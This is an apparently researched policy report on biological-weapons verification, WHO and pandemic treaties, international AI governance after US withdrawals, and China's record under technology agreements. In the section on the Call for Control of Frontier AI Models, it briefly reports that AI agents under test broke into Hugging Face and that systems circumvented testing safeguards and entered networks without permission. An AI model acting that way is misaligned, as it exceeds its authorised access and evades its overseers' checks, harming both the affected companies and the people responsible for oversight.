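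The most detailed account of the August 2026 session is CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the researcher Richard Guthrie. By the support unit's count, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft text when the session ended. They can still reopen any part of it until they adopt the whole text.

| Issue | State of the text after August | Main disagreement |
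|---|---|---|
| Compliance and verification | Nearly all sub-paragraphs agreed | Whether future measures could be legally binding, a phrase the United States questioned |
| Yearly declarations | Agreed | None left, after the United States and Iran had both asked for more time |
| Scientific advice | Much agreed | Whether the new advisory body must decide by consensus; the United States alone rejected a proposed wording on the regional balance of experts |
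| Fund for cooperation and assistance | Open | The United States objected to contributions from donors that are not parties, such as the European Union |
| Export controls and sanctions | Partly agreed | Importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell; exporters want to decide alone |
| Role of the annual meeting of parties | Set aside by the chair | Whether it or another body should oversee the new arrangements |

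NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) highlights exports as a deeply contested issue. The dispute is older than the working group. In Article X, parties promise each other the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Countries that have been refused a licence for a fermenter see the refusal as a broken promise, and some will not accept more checks without easier trade.

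The group is further from verification than these figures suggest. Its main result on verification would be another working group, open to all parties and mandated to develop measures to detect and deter cheating. The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, wants the 2027 review conference to be able to put the group's decisions into effect at once, because the next one is not due until 2032. Even on that schedule, inspectors are unlikely before the 2030s.

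The United States is no longer the main obstacle to agreement. Iran and Russia raised the broader objections in recent sessions, and Russia blocked the agenda of the parties' annual meeting in December 2025. The American objections in August mostly concerned money and wording, although the one about legally binding measures could prove as important as the refusal of 2001. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned on his last working day in Geneva that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie doubts that many parties would pay for another four years of talks after a failure. Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use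 of biological weapons but has no trade clause to dispute.

### Trump's proposal for an AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification ...". He blamed the pandemic on reckless experiments abroad and accused many countries of continuing dangerous research. He spent less than two minutes of his 58-minute speech on the subject. The proposal surprised specialists because the United States had avoided discussing verification for more than two decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant".

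*A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), an article on the disarmament blog The Trench, reports little follow-up. The White House and the State Department published no plan. The article repeats an unconfirmed Geneva rumour that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had the passage added late in the drafting, which would explain the lack of preparation. At a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025, the State Department's Thomas DiNanno suggested using AI to help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said that AI could also "possibly support eventual verification measures" but didn't explain how, and his closing remarks on verification didn't mention AI. The United States submitted no working paper on the idea that month. On the eve of the August 2026 session, the only working paper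 before the group came from Iran.

In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025), a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that diplomats were wrong to dwell on the technical weaknesses. He wanted them to treat the speech as a rare sign of presidential interest and offer Trump projects he would like, such as supplying American AI tools to poorer countries for their declarations. The advice was sensible and would have taken little effort to try. But he was already warning in December 2025 that the opportunity was closing, and the United States hasn't brought a concrete proposal to the working group since.

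An AI system could still translate and compare declarations that nobody now reads together, and check them against scientific papers, patents, customs records and satellite images. It might catch a pattern like Iraq's purchases of growth medium, because foreign suppliers kept records of them. It would have had much less evidence of the Soviet programme, which depended far less on foreign suppliers and published nothing about its weapons work. Software cannot observe work inside a closed laboratory or determine the intentions of the people there.

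AI detection would also produce many false alarms, because weapons programmes are rare. Suppose 10,000 sites worldwide have suitable equipment and ten of them secretly work on weapons. A system that flagged 90% of the guilty sites and only 1% of the innocent ones would be performing very well, but it would flag nine guilty sites and about 100 innocent ones, so only one flag in 12 would be right. A government couldn't accuse another on that basis, but inspectors could use the list to visit about 109 sites instead of 10,000. AI would therefore make inspections more efficient, but it can't replace them. In practice, nobody could establish the 90% figure, because there are too few known weapons programmes to train or test a system on.

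The hardest part of Trump's promise may be making a system that "everyone can trust." Russia and China would have little reason to accept accusations based on an American model trained partly on American intelligence, and Washington would not accept accusations based on a Chinese one. A jointly built system using only public data would be easier to trust, but it would miss more violations. At the December event, a campaigner asked the American speakers how they would show that such a system works and maintain confidence in it, but they sidestepped the questions.

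### What WHO lost when the United States left

WHO doesn't police biological weapons, but it could help detect an attack, which would probably first appear as an unexplained outbreak. Through WHO, governments learn of outbreaks abroad, share samples and agree on which laboratories should test them. WHO has also agreed to support the UN Secretary-General if he investigates an alleged biological attack. A weaker WHO therefore gives governments fewer ways to notice a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

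Trump ordered the withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office. He cited its handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, its openness to political pressure and unfairly high US payments. His criticism of the pandemic response had some merit, because WHO relied on what China chose to tell it and could not investigate there without Chinese consent. He also complained in the order that China paid nearly 90% less than the United States. That was true of total contributions, but most of the gap came from voluntary American donations. China's compulsory dues were about 70% of the American dues.

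The United States was WHO's largest contributor and provided 20% of its budget in 2022 and 2023, according to IDDRI. It gave about $640 million a year in that period, and it left owing about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. In May 2025 the remaining members raised their dues by 20%, which brings in about $90 million a year. China promised $500 million over five years, some of which may overlap with its higher dues. Even if there is no overlap, the two sums replace less than a third of the American money. WHO cut its planned 2026–27 budget by 21%, to $4.2 billion, and expected to lose about 2,400 of its 9,400 posts by mid-2026.

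The cuts partly affected disease surveillance. The United States had been the only funder of WHO's measles laboratory network, which had more than 700 laboratories and cost about $8 million a year. WHO warned in 2025 that the network might have to close. WHO lost American expertise more abruptly. In January 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, told its staff to stop working with WHO immediately. The CDC's influenza laboratory in Atlanta is one of a handful worldwide that help WHO choose the strains for each season's vaccine. CDC scientists still joined the February 2025 meeting on strains by video.

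To get information on outbreaks, the administration has turned to agreements with individual governments, under a global health strategy it published in September 2025. The United States offers several years of health funding, and in return the partner government invests more of its own money and shares outbreak data. Kenya signed the first agreement in December 2025, and more than a dozen African governments had followed by early 2026. The administration argues that direct deals are quicker and give Washington more control over its money, which may well be true for HIV clinics in Kenya.

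As a replacement for WHO's outbreak warnings, the deals have two weaknesses. They only cover governments that want American money, and the United States has no such deal with China, where the pandemic that prompted the exit began. They can also be challenged in partner countries, as in Kenya, where the High Court within days suspended the parts on transferring health data. WHO's system is slow and depends on governments being honest, but it covers nearly every country, including those with poor relations with Washington. California has joined WHO's outbreak response network on its own, which gives its health officials some information but can't restore federal laboratories or money.

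### The health regulations and the Pandemic Agreement

WHO's International Health Regulations are the main binding rules on reporting outbreaks. A government must assess a suspicious event within 48 hours of learning about it, and notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that it may be an international emergency. Changes to the regulations bind every member that doesn't reject them by a deadline. This is unusual in international law, and it allows the rules to change without 190 countries ratifying them.

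In June 2024 WHO members agreed to amend the International Health Regulations. The amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and called for fairer access to medicines and more help for poorer countries. On 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline, Marco Rubio and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. rejected them for the United States, arguing that the terms were vague and could let WHO influence American decisions in an emergency. WHO replied that it can't order lockdowns or any other national measure, and the amendments don't give it that power. The United States had started this round of changes in 2022 by proposing that countries report outbreaks sooner.

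The amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect for most other members in September 2025. The United States rejected them, so it is bound by the older version, if it is still bound at all. Countries outside WHO can be parties to the regulations, as Liechtenstein is, so leaving WHO doesn't clearly end the American duty to report outbreaks.

The Pandemic Agreement is a separate treaty, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025 after the United States had stopped negotiating. It explicitly denies WHO any authority over national laws or lockdowns. Under its central bargain, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and companies that use the system would set aside 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments for WHO during a pandemic, with at least half of that donated. Poorer countries had complained during COVID-19 that they supplied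 data but then had to wait behind richer countries for vaccines.

Members left the details to an annex, and governments can't sign or ratify the agreement until members finish it, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). Members missed their first deadline in May 2026. news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that nine rounds of talks have ended without agreement and that more will follow from January to March. Members now aim to finish by the May 2027 World Health Assembly, WHO's yearly meeting, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

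Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, describes the September round for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. Delegates disagreed about which pathogens to cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and who should supervise them. He found the mood calm and some positions closer. Rich and poor countries had the same disagreement while the United States was taking part, so its absence is probably not the main cause of the delay. But its absence makes the agreement less valuable, because many of the companies that would supply the medicines are American and their government won't require them to join. Washington's health deals also offer countries an alternative, in which they can exchange samples and data for American money now instead of a share of future vaccines.

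### Biological misuse of AI

At the opening of the August session, the working group's chair pointed to recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature. One early example, published in September 2025, involved viruses that infect only bacteria. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, an article for the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) counts AI among the threats that new measures under the convention should cover.

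The AI companies' warnings are mostly about general-purpose chatbots. In May 2025 Anthropic released a new model under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July, and both companies have since kept such safeguards on their strongest models. Neither company has reported that anyone made such a weapon with its model's help. Their tests mainly measure knowledge and planning, while growing and spreading a pathogen also takes practical skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. However, the cult lacked expert advice on what was going wrong, and an AI model might be able to supply it.

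AI would let a government run a smaller and faster secret weapons programme, with fewer staff and purchases for foreign intelligence to notice. Visits and declarations would then matter more than they did in 2001, although the objection that inspectors can't tell defensive work from offensive work would be just as strong. Small groups are better checked by the companies that sell synthetic DNA, which can compare orders with known pathogens and refuse suspicious customers. The administration supported this in its AI plan of July 2025, which called for federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. The convention obliges each party to prevent biological weapons on its own territory, but it doesn't mention DNA orders, so a buyer can look for a supplier in a country with looser rules.

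If prevention failed, governments would need to establish whether an outbreak was deliberate. The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged attack at any member's request, using experts and laboratories that governments offer. In October 2026 Russia, China and 16 other countries asked him to review the rules for these investigations, which date from 1989, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The rules predate modern genetic sequencing, so a review could improve them. Russia could also use a review to try to put the investigations under the Security Council, where it has a veto.

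## AI rules negotiated without American consent

Governments had agreed on general principles for AI by 2019. They issued their first joint text on frontier AI in 2023 and have written many more on AI since. American diplomats helped write most of these texts until the end of 2024. Since January 2025 the United States has refused most of the new ones, although it signed a declaration in India in February 2026.

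| Date | Text or vote | Support | American position |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Signed |
| March 2024 | First UN General Assembly resolution on AI | Passed without a vote | Proposed it |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | Nine countries and the EU on the first day | Signed, has not ratified |
| September 2024 | Seoul blueprint on military AI | About 60 countries | Endorsed |
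| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries | Refused |
| August 2025 | UN resolution creating the scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Passed without a vote | Did not force a vote, then objected |
| February 2026 | A Coruña declaration on military AI | 35 of the 85 countries attending | Refused |
| February 2026 | UN vote appointing the scientific panel | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | Voted against |
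| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | 88 countries and organisations | Signed |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Did not sign |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Six countries and ten companies | Took part in the meeting, did not sign |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration saw "substantial risks" in deliberate misuse of frontier AI and in losing control of it, Computer Weekly reported, but they promised little beyond further study. They agreed to investigate possible "catastrophic" harms and to support an international network of safety research, according to Deseret News (2023). The declaration remains the only multilateral text devoted to frontier AI that both the United States and China have signed. At the follow-up summit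 in Seoul in May 2024, the United States signed the ministers' statement and China did not.

The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty in the table. Negotiators disagreed mainly over whether its duties should cover private companies as well as governments. The European Commission wanted companies included, while American negotiators, supported by several other non-EU countries, wanted them left out. Under the final text, each party decides whether to apply the duties to companies or to deal with them through "other appropriate measures". Parties may also exempt work on national security. The convention enters into force once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. That had not happened by the end of 2025, more than a year after the convention opened for signature.

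American policy on military AI changed in a similar way. In 2023 the Biden administration launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries endorsed. It also supported the results of two summits, in The Hague that year and in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed the final text. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it, down from about 60 in Seoul.

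The United States refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, three weeks into Trump's second term. France's statement called for open, inclusive, ethical and environmentally sustainable AI, and contained less about dangerous capabilities than the Bletchley text. China and India signed. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Britain also refused, but for nearly the opposite reason, complaining that the statement was vague on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security.

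The United States made an exception to its pattern at the next summit, in New Delhi a year later, and signed the declaration, as did China and Britain. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser and the head of the delegation, had told the meeting that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration is voluntary and mostly concerns spreading the benefits of AI, and critics found it too general to mean much. The administration was evidently willing to sign a declaration as long as it created no body and set no limits.

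### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and write a yearly summary of the evidence. Under the resolution, this summary must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. The dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments and others, with the first two sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

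The United States let the resolution pass without a vote. A month later Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". When the General Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, only Paraguay joined the United States in opposing them. Ukraine and Tunisia abstained, and America's European and Asian allies voted in favour along with China and Russia. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and objected to how the Secretary-General had chosen its members from more than 2,600 candidates.

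Two American academics sit on the panel, the same number as from China, even though the United States voted against it. The vote may matter more for the panel's access to information, because the panel cannot compel companies to answer questions. In September 2026 it published a brief on the risk of losing human control over AI. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the brief and encouraged frontier AI companies and state safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency. American companies can still choose to help, but their government voted against the panel, and they gain little by volunteering embarrassing facts.

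### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the most ambitious text so far. It followed a summer of accidents with AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. In July a group of agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Signatories of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cite systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and entering real computer networks without permission. They make three demands:

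1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before they deploy a model and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that all regions have access to expertise and trusted testing.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross thresholds of capability.

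Early reports disagreed on how many countries had signed, mainly because they counted different things. The list published at launch has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Some outlets reported this as 22 countries. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries besides the Commission. The 20 on the launch list are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. France, Britain, Italy, Poland, India, Japan and South Korea are not on it. Other leaders can still join.

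Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA is an apt model for the long term. However, the signatories created no agency or testing regime and did not define the thresholds that would bring governments together, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). UN members would have to negotiate all of that.

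Some campaigners thought the Call was too slow. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could already enforce their AI and computer crime laws against the leading companies, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted every country to license AI companies and bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, also asked for a halt to AI systems that improve themselves. Both proposals rely on national power over companies, so they don't require Washington and Beijing to agree on a treaty first.

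Progress since September has mainly been more declarations. On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, mostly by video, to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Governments and developers are to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository, and improve warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise ways to shut down their systems, and governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

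Six governments signed the Paris Call: France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already signed the Call for Control, so the meeting added only one government. It also brought in companies, which were not among the signatories in September. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the text contains no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

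A few governments are looking for smaller forums to continue the work. Norway will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain, which signed neither call, issued a joint statement with Norway that covers AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Britain also plans to press for international standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027. None of these steps opens negotiations on the institution that Stubb and Støre proposed.

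### The White House accord

On 29 September, eight days after the launch of the Call for Control, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and is not enforceable in court, though Trump called it morally binding. In October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

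The accord and the Call for Control overlap more than the politics around them suggests. Both assume that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own safety, and both would bring in outsiders. They differ on who would learn the results. Under the Call, governments would report serious incidents to one another, and an international body might check compliance. The accord gives other governments no role, so a Finnish or Kenyan official who wants to know whether an American model is safe has to rely on what the company or the White House chooses to publish.

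The accord's great advantage is its signatories. All six companies except the chipmaker Nvidia build frontier models in the United States, where a president could put considerable pressure on them, and Google and Meta signed it although they have stayed out of the Paris Call. Its weakness is that it relies on the goodwill of one administration and of the companies it is supposed to restrain. A later president, or a company under commercial pressure, could drop it without notice, though breaking a promise made publicly at the White House would be awkward.

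### Washington's objections and the replies

The administration argues that international AI rules would slow innovation, hand control to distant bodies, encourage censorship and help China. These arguments are stronger against some texts than others.

The innovation argument has some support in Europe. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties in its AI Act for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028, after companies and several governments complained about the burden. But the organisers of the Call for Control deliberately did not ask for a pause or a slowdown, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Testing a model before release takes time and money, but the companies in the White House accord have already accepted outside auditors. The administration therefore seems to object more to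 having checks imposed from abroad than to the checks themselves.

None of the texts that the United States has refused would give an international body control over a company. The UN panel writes reports, the Dialogue is a meeting, and the Call only asks UN members to "explore" an institution. The administration could reasonably answer that it still fears centralised control because institutions grow. The IAEA started in 1957 by promoting civilian nuclear power and inspecting the few projects that states submitted to it. It began to inspect the whole nuclear programme of most countries only after the NPT entered into force. A government that never wants AI inspectors in its data centres therefore has some reason to object at the first step. But the United States would have more influence over the later steps if it took part, since UN members could hardly build a working inspectorate for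 frontier AI over American opposition.

Vance made the censorship argument in Paris, saying that American AI must stay free of ideological bias and must not become a tool of authoritarian censorship. He also criticised European rules on online platforms. In its AI plan of July 2025, the administration complained of vague international codes that promote cultural agendas at odds with American values. The argument fits the Paris statement, which has language on diversity and inclusion, better than the later texts. The Call for Control deals with testing, incidents and verification, and the three dangers Stubb mentioned when explaining it were biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI agents and autonomous weapons. A government worried about speech could ask to limit an agreement to such dangers.

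The American representative who opposed the UN panel also warned against ceding authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. China does work hard at the UN and in standards bodies, and it has proposed an international AI organisation of its own. However, China and Russia are both outside the Call for Control, so this objection can't explain the American absence there. Linzer and Bhatia favour taking part in the forums that China does join. They argue that the United States has used such meetings to head off rules that would hurt its companies and to open foreign markets to them, and that dealing with countries one at a time is a poor substitute. They cite OpenAI's plan to sell "Democratic AI" abroad, which relies on foreign governments adopting standards that suit American products. The administration's decision to compete for influence in the telecommunication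 union suggests that it accepts part of this argument.

Trump has been less systematic. At the UN on 22 September he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Around the same time he called the wider alarm a "hoax" and wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). But that same week he agreed to an incident channel with China, so he accepts some international arrangements as long as he can negotiate them directly with one rival.

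### What American absence changes

The clearest effect is that the texts reach few of the companies building the most advanced AI. American companies make the strongest general-purpose models, followed by Chinese companies. No country on the launch list of the Call for Control is home to a developer at that level. Canada has Cohere and Germany has Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, but both are far smaller. If every signatory made testing mandatory for its own companies, hardly any frontier model would be affected until its maker wanted to sell it in one of those countries.

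American absence also limits verification. An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA would need to enter laboratories and data centres, and most of those that matter for frontier AI are in the United States and China. Other governments could still set standards and report incidents to each other, but they would learn of incidents inside American laboratories only if the companies disclosed them. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, but a treaty is partly meant for cases in which a company would prefer not to.

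Drafters weaken texts in the hope of an American signature, and they don't always get much in return. The best example is the Council of Europe convention. Its negotiators made its duties towards companies optional largely to suit the United States, which then signed but did not ratify. The other countries now have a weaker treaty without the American participation that was supposed to justify it, though each can still repair some of the damage by choosing to apply the duties to its companies. Stubb made a concession in advance in September. He told POLITICO that he personally wanted a new body like the IAEA within the UN, but he left its form open so that doubts about the UN would not stop the initiative, according to InfoCom. That was probably sensible, since he hopes that both the United States and China will join, but he has not yet received anything in return.

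It is harder to tell how far other governments hold back because of Washington. At A Coruña, delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate to sign. India belongs to the American-led Pax Silica initiative on technology supply chains and has stayed out of China's AI organisation, according to The Tribune. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in Macron's November meeting but stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. These governments may well be avoiding a quarrel with their main security partner, but they also have their own reasons. India has long argued that rules on AI could freeze the gap between rich and poor countries, and Britain denied in 2025 that it had refused to sign the Paris statement to please Trump.

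Other governments have not waited either. Australia, Canada and Germany rely heavily on the United States for their security, and all three signed the Call for Control. Singapore, which trades with both powers, signed as well. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that effective safeguards need international cooperation because AI risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Signing was easy because the text contains no duties, and a binding treaty that Washington actively opposed would test these governments' independence much more.

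### Rules that reach American companies anyway

The EU's AI Act is the main AI law that can bind American companies even if their government opposes it. It applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

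This partly answers Spielkamp's question about why governments should wait for a treaty. Eight of the 20 countries on the Call's launch list belong to the EU, and for them much of the first demand is already law. But the law has a large gap. Because it is tied to the market, it generally exempts research, testing and development before a company releases a model, although the Commission expects developers of the riskiest models to manage risks throughout development. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. A company can also withhold a model from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with models that handle images, and keep developing it at home.

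Washington can also retaliate against enforcement. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In December 2025 his administration revoked the American visas of several prominent Europeans over their work on rules for online platforms, which Linzer and Bhatia say weakens the trust of potential partners. The Commission has not repealed its rules on frontier models in response. It is less clear whether it will impose a large fine on an American AI company while the EU needs American help on Ukraine.

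American companies have signed texts that their government rejects or ignores. In 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that shows developers how to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the law. The signatures are weak evidence that these companies act independently of Washington, because the Act binds them whether or not they sign, and the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

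The Paris Call is a better test because it isn't backed by law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, along with seven smaller companies. Google had signed the European code but did not sign the Call, and Meta signed neither. So some leading American companies will support international texts that their government hasn't signed, at least when they could already keep most of the promises. The US government did not punish them for signing, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had joined the meeting. Amodei and Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, had gone further on 23 September, telling the Security Council that they wanted international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

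The most useful surviving cooperation is probably the network of government AI testing institutes. The United States helped found it in November 2024 with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, and was its first chair. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety", but kept it in the network. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Signatories of the Paris Call plan to use the network's work for their common evaluation framework, according to ABC Color.

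The institutes compare methods and run joint tests, which requires no treaty and little political agreement. Singapore's institute also helps develop evaluation tools and shared practices, and OpenAI highlighted it in an article on building safety standards, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Since 2024, Britain's institute has tested several American models before their release. British officials can therefore learn things about American models that the UN panel can't, even though Britain and the United States have no treaty on the subject.

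All of this access is voluntary. OpenAI or Anthropic could stop giving Britain early versions of its models, and the American government could discourage them from sharing on national security grounds, particularly as models become better at cyberattacks. The companies have reasons to continue, since the British institute's skilled testers help them find and fix weaknesses before release. But a company is most likely to refuse when it has something to hide or is racing to release before a rival, so the Call's signatories want to make testing mandatory. Only American law could currently require it for models that American companies keep inside their own laboratories.

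## China's record in international technology agreements

Rules for frontier AI would do little good unless they covered China, which has the strongest developers outside the United States. Other governments have to judge whether Beijing would follow them, and its conduct under older agreements on dangerous or valuable technology is the best evidence they have. China stayed outside most of these agreements until the 1990s. Mao Zedong's government regarded arms control as a way for the superpowers to keep their lead, and the People's Republic did not take over the Chinese seat at the UN until 1971. China joined or signed seven of the eleven agreements in the table between 1991 and 2004.

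| Agreement | China's status | Main duty | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Joined in 1984 | Never make or keep biological weapons | Files yearly declarations. Washington suspects some military research, and no inspectors can check |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | Joined in 1991 | End production of CFC gases by 2010 | Closed its declared plants in 2007, but illegal production of CFC-11 followed |
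| NPT | Joined in 1992, after years of calling it discriminatory | Not help others to get nuclear weapons; pursue disarmament | Sold Pakistan magnets for uranium centrifuges in the mid-1990s, then promised not to aid uninspected sites and seems largely to have kept the promise. Is enlarging its own arsenal and declines talks on limits |
| Nuclear test ban | Signed in 1996, has not ratified | Not defeat the treaty's purpose | Has announced no test since July 1996. Washington says it has tested in secret |
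| Law of the sea convention | Joined in 1996 | Keep to the convention's maritime zones; accept most binding rulings | Rejected the 2016 ruling on the South China Sea |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Joined in 1997 | Destroy weapons and production sites; accept inspections | Declared former production sites and has hosted several hundred inspections. Washington suspects research on incapacitating drugs |
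| WTO | Joined in 2001 | Protect foreign patents; not demand technology in return for permission to invest | Usually changes a rule after losing a case, as with its rare earth quotas in 2015. Washington says subsidies and informal pressure continue |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Joined in 2004 | Sell reactors only to countries that open all their nuclear sites to the IAEA, apart from the recognised nuclear powers | Built more reactors in Pakistan, claiming that an older contract covered them. Other members disputed this |
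| International Health Regulations | Bound since 2007 | Report possible international emergencies quickly | Reported a new bird flu promptly in 2013. Was slow and secretive about the Wuhan outbreak |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Applied in 2004; members have not admitted it | None, beyond its own promises to the United States | Adopted a similar export list in 2002. Washington still sanctions Chinese firms for selling missile parts to Pakistan and Iran |
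| Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use exports | Outside; members have never invited it | None | Runs its own export controls, which it has used since 2023 to restrict metals that chipmakers need |

China hasn't withdrawn from any of these agreements. When it dislikes a rule, it usually remains a party and disputes what the rule means. Its partners can therefore be fairly confident that China will still be a member in ten years, which they can't assume about the United States. But membership is weak evidence of how China behaves. Outsiders know most about its conduct where they can visit a site or take measurements from abroad.

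### CFC-11 and the monitors on Jeju

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to blow plastic foam for insulation, and it destroys the ozone layer. In 1999 a fund that rich countries had set up under the Montreal Protocol agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC plants, and China finished closing them ahead of the deadline. The protocol banned all countries from making the gas for such uses after 2010. Old foam and refrigerators would keep leaking it for decades, but the amount in the air should have fallen at a predictable rate.

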